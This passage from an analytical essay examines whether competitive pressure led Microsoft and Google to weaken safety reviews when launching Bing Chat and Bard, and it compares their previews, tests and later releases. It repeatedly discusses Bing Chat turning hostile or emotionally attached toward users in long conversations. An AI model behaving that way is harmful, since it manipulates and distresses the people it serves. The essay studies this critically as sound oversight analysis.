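Of the two companies, only Google is documented to have overridden its reviewers, yet Bard was calmer than Bing Chat. A company can evidently disregard its reviewers without a public disaster, and Bing Chat's behaviour does not prove that anyone at Microsoft disregarded theirs. Google used a smaller model, trained it with human feedback, limited its conversations and gave selected testers six weeks with it. Any of these might have helped keep Bard calm, but it is hard to tell which did.

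Competition also gave Google reasons to be careful. The fall in Alphabet's shares showed how much a single wrong answer could cost a company that depended on trust in its search results. Liedtke notes that Google's advertising had brought in more than $220 billion the year before. Google also benefited from releasing its chatbot after Microsoft, because it could see how Microsoft's failed first.

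### The case that the race overrode the review

Gary Marcus takes the harshest view, that Microsoft launched the bot knowing how it could behave. Gwern Branwen, in his comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, argues that Microsoft rushed the model's fine-tuning. The combined argument is that Microsoft moved its launch forward to counter Google, that it had received warnings, and that more time would have revealed or fixed the fault.

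The evidence for the earlier date comes from The Verge's unnamed sources, and the change was a couple of weeks at most. The day after the launch, Jordi Ribas, the head of search, said in an interview that there had not been enough time to erase the name Sydney from the system, which suggests that the team ran short of time. A leftover code name is a cosmetic fault that many companies would accept. But criticism of the bot's behaviour had not yet begun, so Ribas was not defending himself against it, and his remark shows that Microsoft launched with known work unfinished.

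TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* claims more in its headline than the evidence supports. Microsoft launched after a warning, but that does not show that it ignored the warning. Its executives may have discussed OpenAI's advice and decided that the waiting list and filters were enough. That would have been a poor decision, but the people responsible would have made it knowing the risk, as a review is meant to ensure. If the advice never reached the reviewers, or reached them after the date was fixed, the charge that competition overrode the review would be much stronger.

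The claim that competition left too little time is weak when applied to testing, because more of the same tests would still not have measured hostility or affection. It is stronger when applied to training, because more training might have made the bot calmer even if no tester had noticed that it could be hostile.

The calmer, finished version of GPT-4 gives some idea of what waiting could have achieved. If Microsoft had held Bing Chat back for five weeks until that version came out, it might have avoided much of the trouble and would still have opened its chatbot a week before Bard. On the same generous assumption as before, a full point of search-advertising share from the first day, the delay would have cost

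$2 billion × 5/52 ≈ $190 million

or about 1% of Microsoft's yearly advertising revenue. The real cost as Microsoft saw it was probably the publicity, since Google had already announced Bard and would have had the attention to itself for five weeks.

This comparison has weaknesses. ChatGPT did not search the live web when OpenAI released GPT-4, and it did not use Bing's metaprompt, so the finished model might have behaved worse in Bing than it did in ChatGPT. OpenAI may also have learned from Bing Chat's public failures during those five weeks. And if Microsoft had waited, Google might have opened Bard on a different date.

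Ordinary project documents could settle the matter. Comparing a test plan from early January with the tests completed by 7 February would show whether Microsoft dropped any when it moved the event. The minutes of the Deployment Safety Board would show whether OpenAI's staff objected at its meetings and who answered them. If Microsoft ran every planned test and the reviewers considered OpenAI's advice, competition would have affected the date but not the review. On the present evidence, competition made Microsoft less willing to wait for a better-trained model, but the evidence that it forced reviewers to give way is much stronger for Google than for Microsoft.

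### Microsoft's case for the preview

Microsoft executives, including Yusuf Mehdi, Natasha Crampton and Sarah Bird, defend the limited preview as part of the review. They argue that no laboratory can reproduce what the public will do, that a restricted release limits the harm, and that Microsoft found the problem and fixed it. Google's Hsiao and Collins made a similar claim for Bard, calling feedback from more people "the next critical step" in improving it.

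The Decoder argues that the quick release is easy to fault under Microsoft's own rules for responsible AI. But it adds that Microsoft may have been right to let people use the bot early if large AI models can benefit society only when companies develop them together with society. This is a reasonable argument for involving the public at some stage, but it leaves open how many people a company should involve and how much it should find out first.

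Several of Bing Chat's failures were simple enough to find in laboratory testing, though such testing misses some problems. A preview is a poor reason to skip tests that Microsoft could have run itself in a day.

Microsoft used a waiting list, but a preview that passed a million users in about two weeks was hardly small, and Microsoft did not need nearly so many to find the fault. In the earlier invented example, where one session in 5,000 goes badly wrong, a preview with 15,000 sessions would produce three failures on average:

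15,000 × 1/5,000 = 3

A much smaller preview could therefore have served the purpose of discovery while exposing far fewer people to a hostile or lovesick bot.

A good reply is that somebody has to notice the three failures, and the complaints from India sat on Microsoft's forum for months. The preview worked partly because users posted their conversations where reporters could see them, which a larger release made more likely. But Microsoft held the transcripts and could have looked for bad ones itself, as it later did when deciding how far to raise the cap. If the discovery depended on newspapers, the public was doing monitoring that Microsoft should have done.

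In Microsoft's favour, it responded quickly, and nobody has reported that the February conversations led to a serious injury. But the company has not shown that a bad result could have stopped the next stage of the release. In a drug trial, for example, researchers decide beforehand which results will make them halt. Microsoft kept widening access before it had finished its repairs, which suggests that it was fitting them around a planned expansion.

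A document from before 7 February that set conditions for admitting more users would be strong evidence for Microsoft's account, especially if it included a rate of harmful conversations at which the rollout would pause. Whatever Google's reviewers thought of the result, its use of trusted testers had the advantage of creating a stage between the announcement and the public release when the company could still change the product without telling paying advertisers or millions of users that it was taking something away.

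### The case that Microsoft's tests would have missed the fault anyway

Kevin Scott came closest to arguing that no amount of testing before release would have found the problem when he said that conversations like Kevin Roose's were impossible to discover in a laboratory. It is easier to defend the more moderate claim that Microsoft would have missed the problem even with another two weeks or two months, because few people in the industry were testing how chatbots behaved over long conversations, and Microsoft's categories of harm did not include taking offence or falling in love.

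The moderate version is quite a good description of what Microsoft's tests covered. It is less convincing as a claim about what Microsoft could have tested, because the company could have used the simulator it already had to test for hostility.

In an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, Marcus pointed out that ChatGPT and Bing Chat were "close siblings", yet ChatGPT seldom behaved like Bing Chat unless users tricked it. The methods of the time could therefore produce a less hostile chatbot. This does not prove that they could have detected the fault in a more hostile one, because good training can prevent a problem that nobody knows how to measure. But Microsoft had a public standard for comparison, and its testers could have tried the same awkward conversation on both bots and compared how hostile the replies were.

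Google's reviewers warned that users could become emotionally attached to a chatbot. If they wrote this in March, they already had Bing Chat as an example and deserve less credit for foresight.

Microsoft and OpenAI could still test this view if they kept the early GPT-4 and the metaprompt used at the launch. Staff could use the January 2023 version of the simulator to write a few hundred conversations in which a user contradicts the bot or asks about its feelings, then count the hostile or lovesick replies. Finding almost none would mean the fault was hard to detect before the public got access, while a dozen would show that the methods were good enough but Microsoft had not used them to look for the problem. The experiment would have to exclude web pages published after the launch, because articles about Sydney could influence the replies.

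Competition could still have weakened the review even if the tests would have missed the fault on any schedule. Commercial pressure can affect who designs the tests and what they consider important long before a launch date is set. For example, if Microsoft had not cut its Ethics and Society team in October 2022, the larger team might have anticipated that the bot could become hostile to its user, though Microsoft's ethicists had mostly warned of other harms.

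The two explanations are therefore more compatible than their supporters suggest. Microsoft's tests had a gap that a short delay would not have closed, and pressure to release OpenAI's models may have helped create that gap months earlier. Showing that it did would require knowing who proposed the test categories and whether someone suggested testing the bot's manner and was turned down, and none of that information is public.

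### Later release decisions

If competition regularly leads companies to override reviews, they should have made similar decisions as competition intensified. Later cases only partly support this, because public criticism sometimes delayed a product and the companies' internal reasons are often unknown.

Microsoft faced such a decision in 2024 with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved images of users' screens so they could search their past activity. Microsoft had planned to ship it in June on a new line of computers that it was promoting as leaders in AI. After security researchers showed that an intruder could read the stored data, Microsoft made the feature optional, then postponed it a few days before the computers went on sale. Microsoft seems to have acted more because of the publicity than because of internal tests, since it had announced the feature as nearly ready. Commercial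 pressure did not prevent the delay, but the internal review had again let through a problem that outsiders found quickly.

Google's record after Bard gives more support to the view that the race lowered standards. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, recalls that the company released its first Gemini model in December 2023, then faced a backlash over historically inaccurate images and admitted it had "missed the mark". Its search summaries later included AI-written advice to eat glue and rocks. By then Google had had well over a year to adjust to the surprise of ChatGPT, so a sudden emergency does not explain these errors well. Continued competitive pressure could explain them, but so could testing that repeatedly missed problems for technical reasons.

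Pichai said in 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. When ChatGPT came out, he said, Google's product "still had a lot of issues" and was not at a level that people would have accepted from Google. His remark fits what employees told Bloomberg, that Google had been cautious until a rival released first, though he had reason to present a late start as good judgement. Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

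The roles had reversed by December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Google's Gemini 3. According to a memo first reported by The Information, OpenAI would postpone other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said that it outperformed Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. Competition clearly changed the company's priorities and delayed its advertising plans, but Goldman does not report that anyone shortened a safety review to meet the model's release date.
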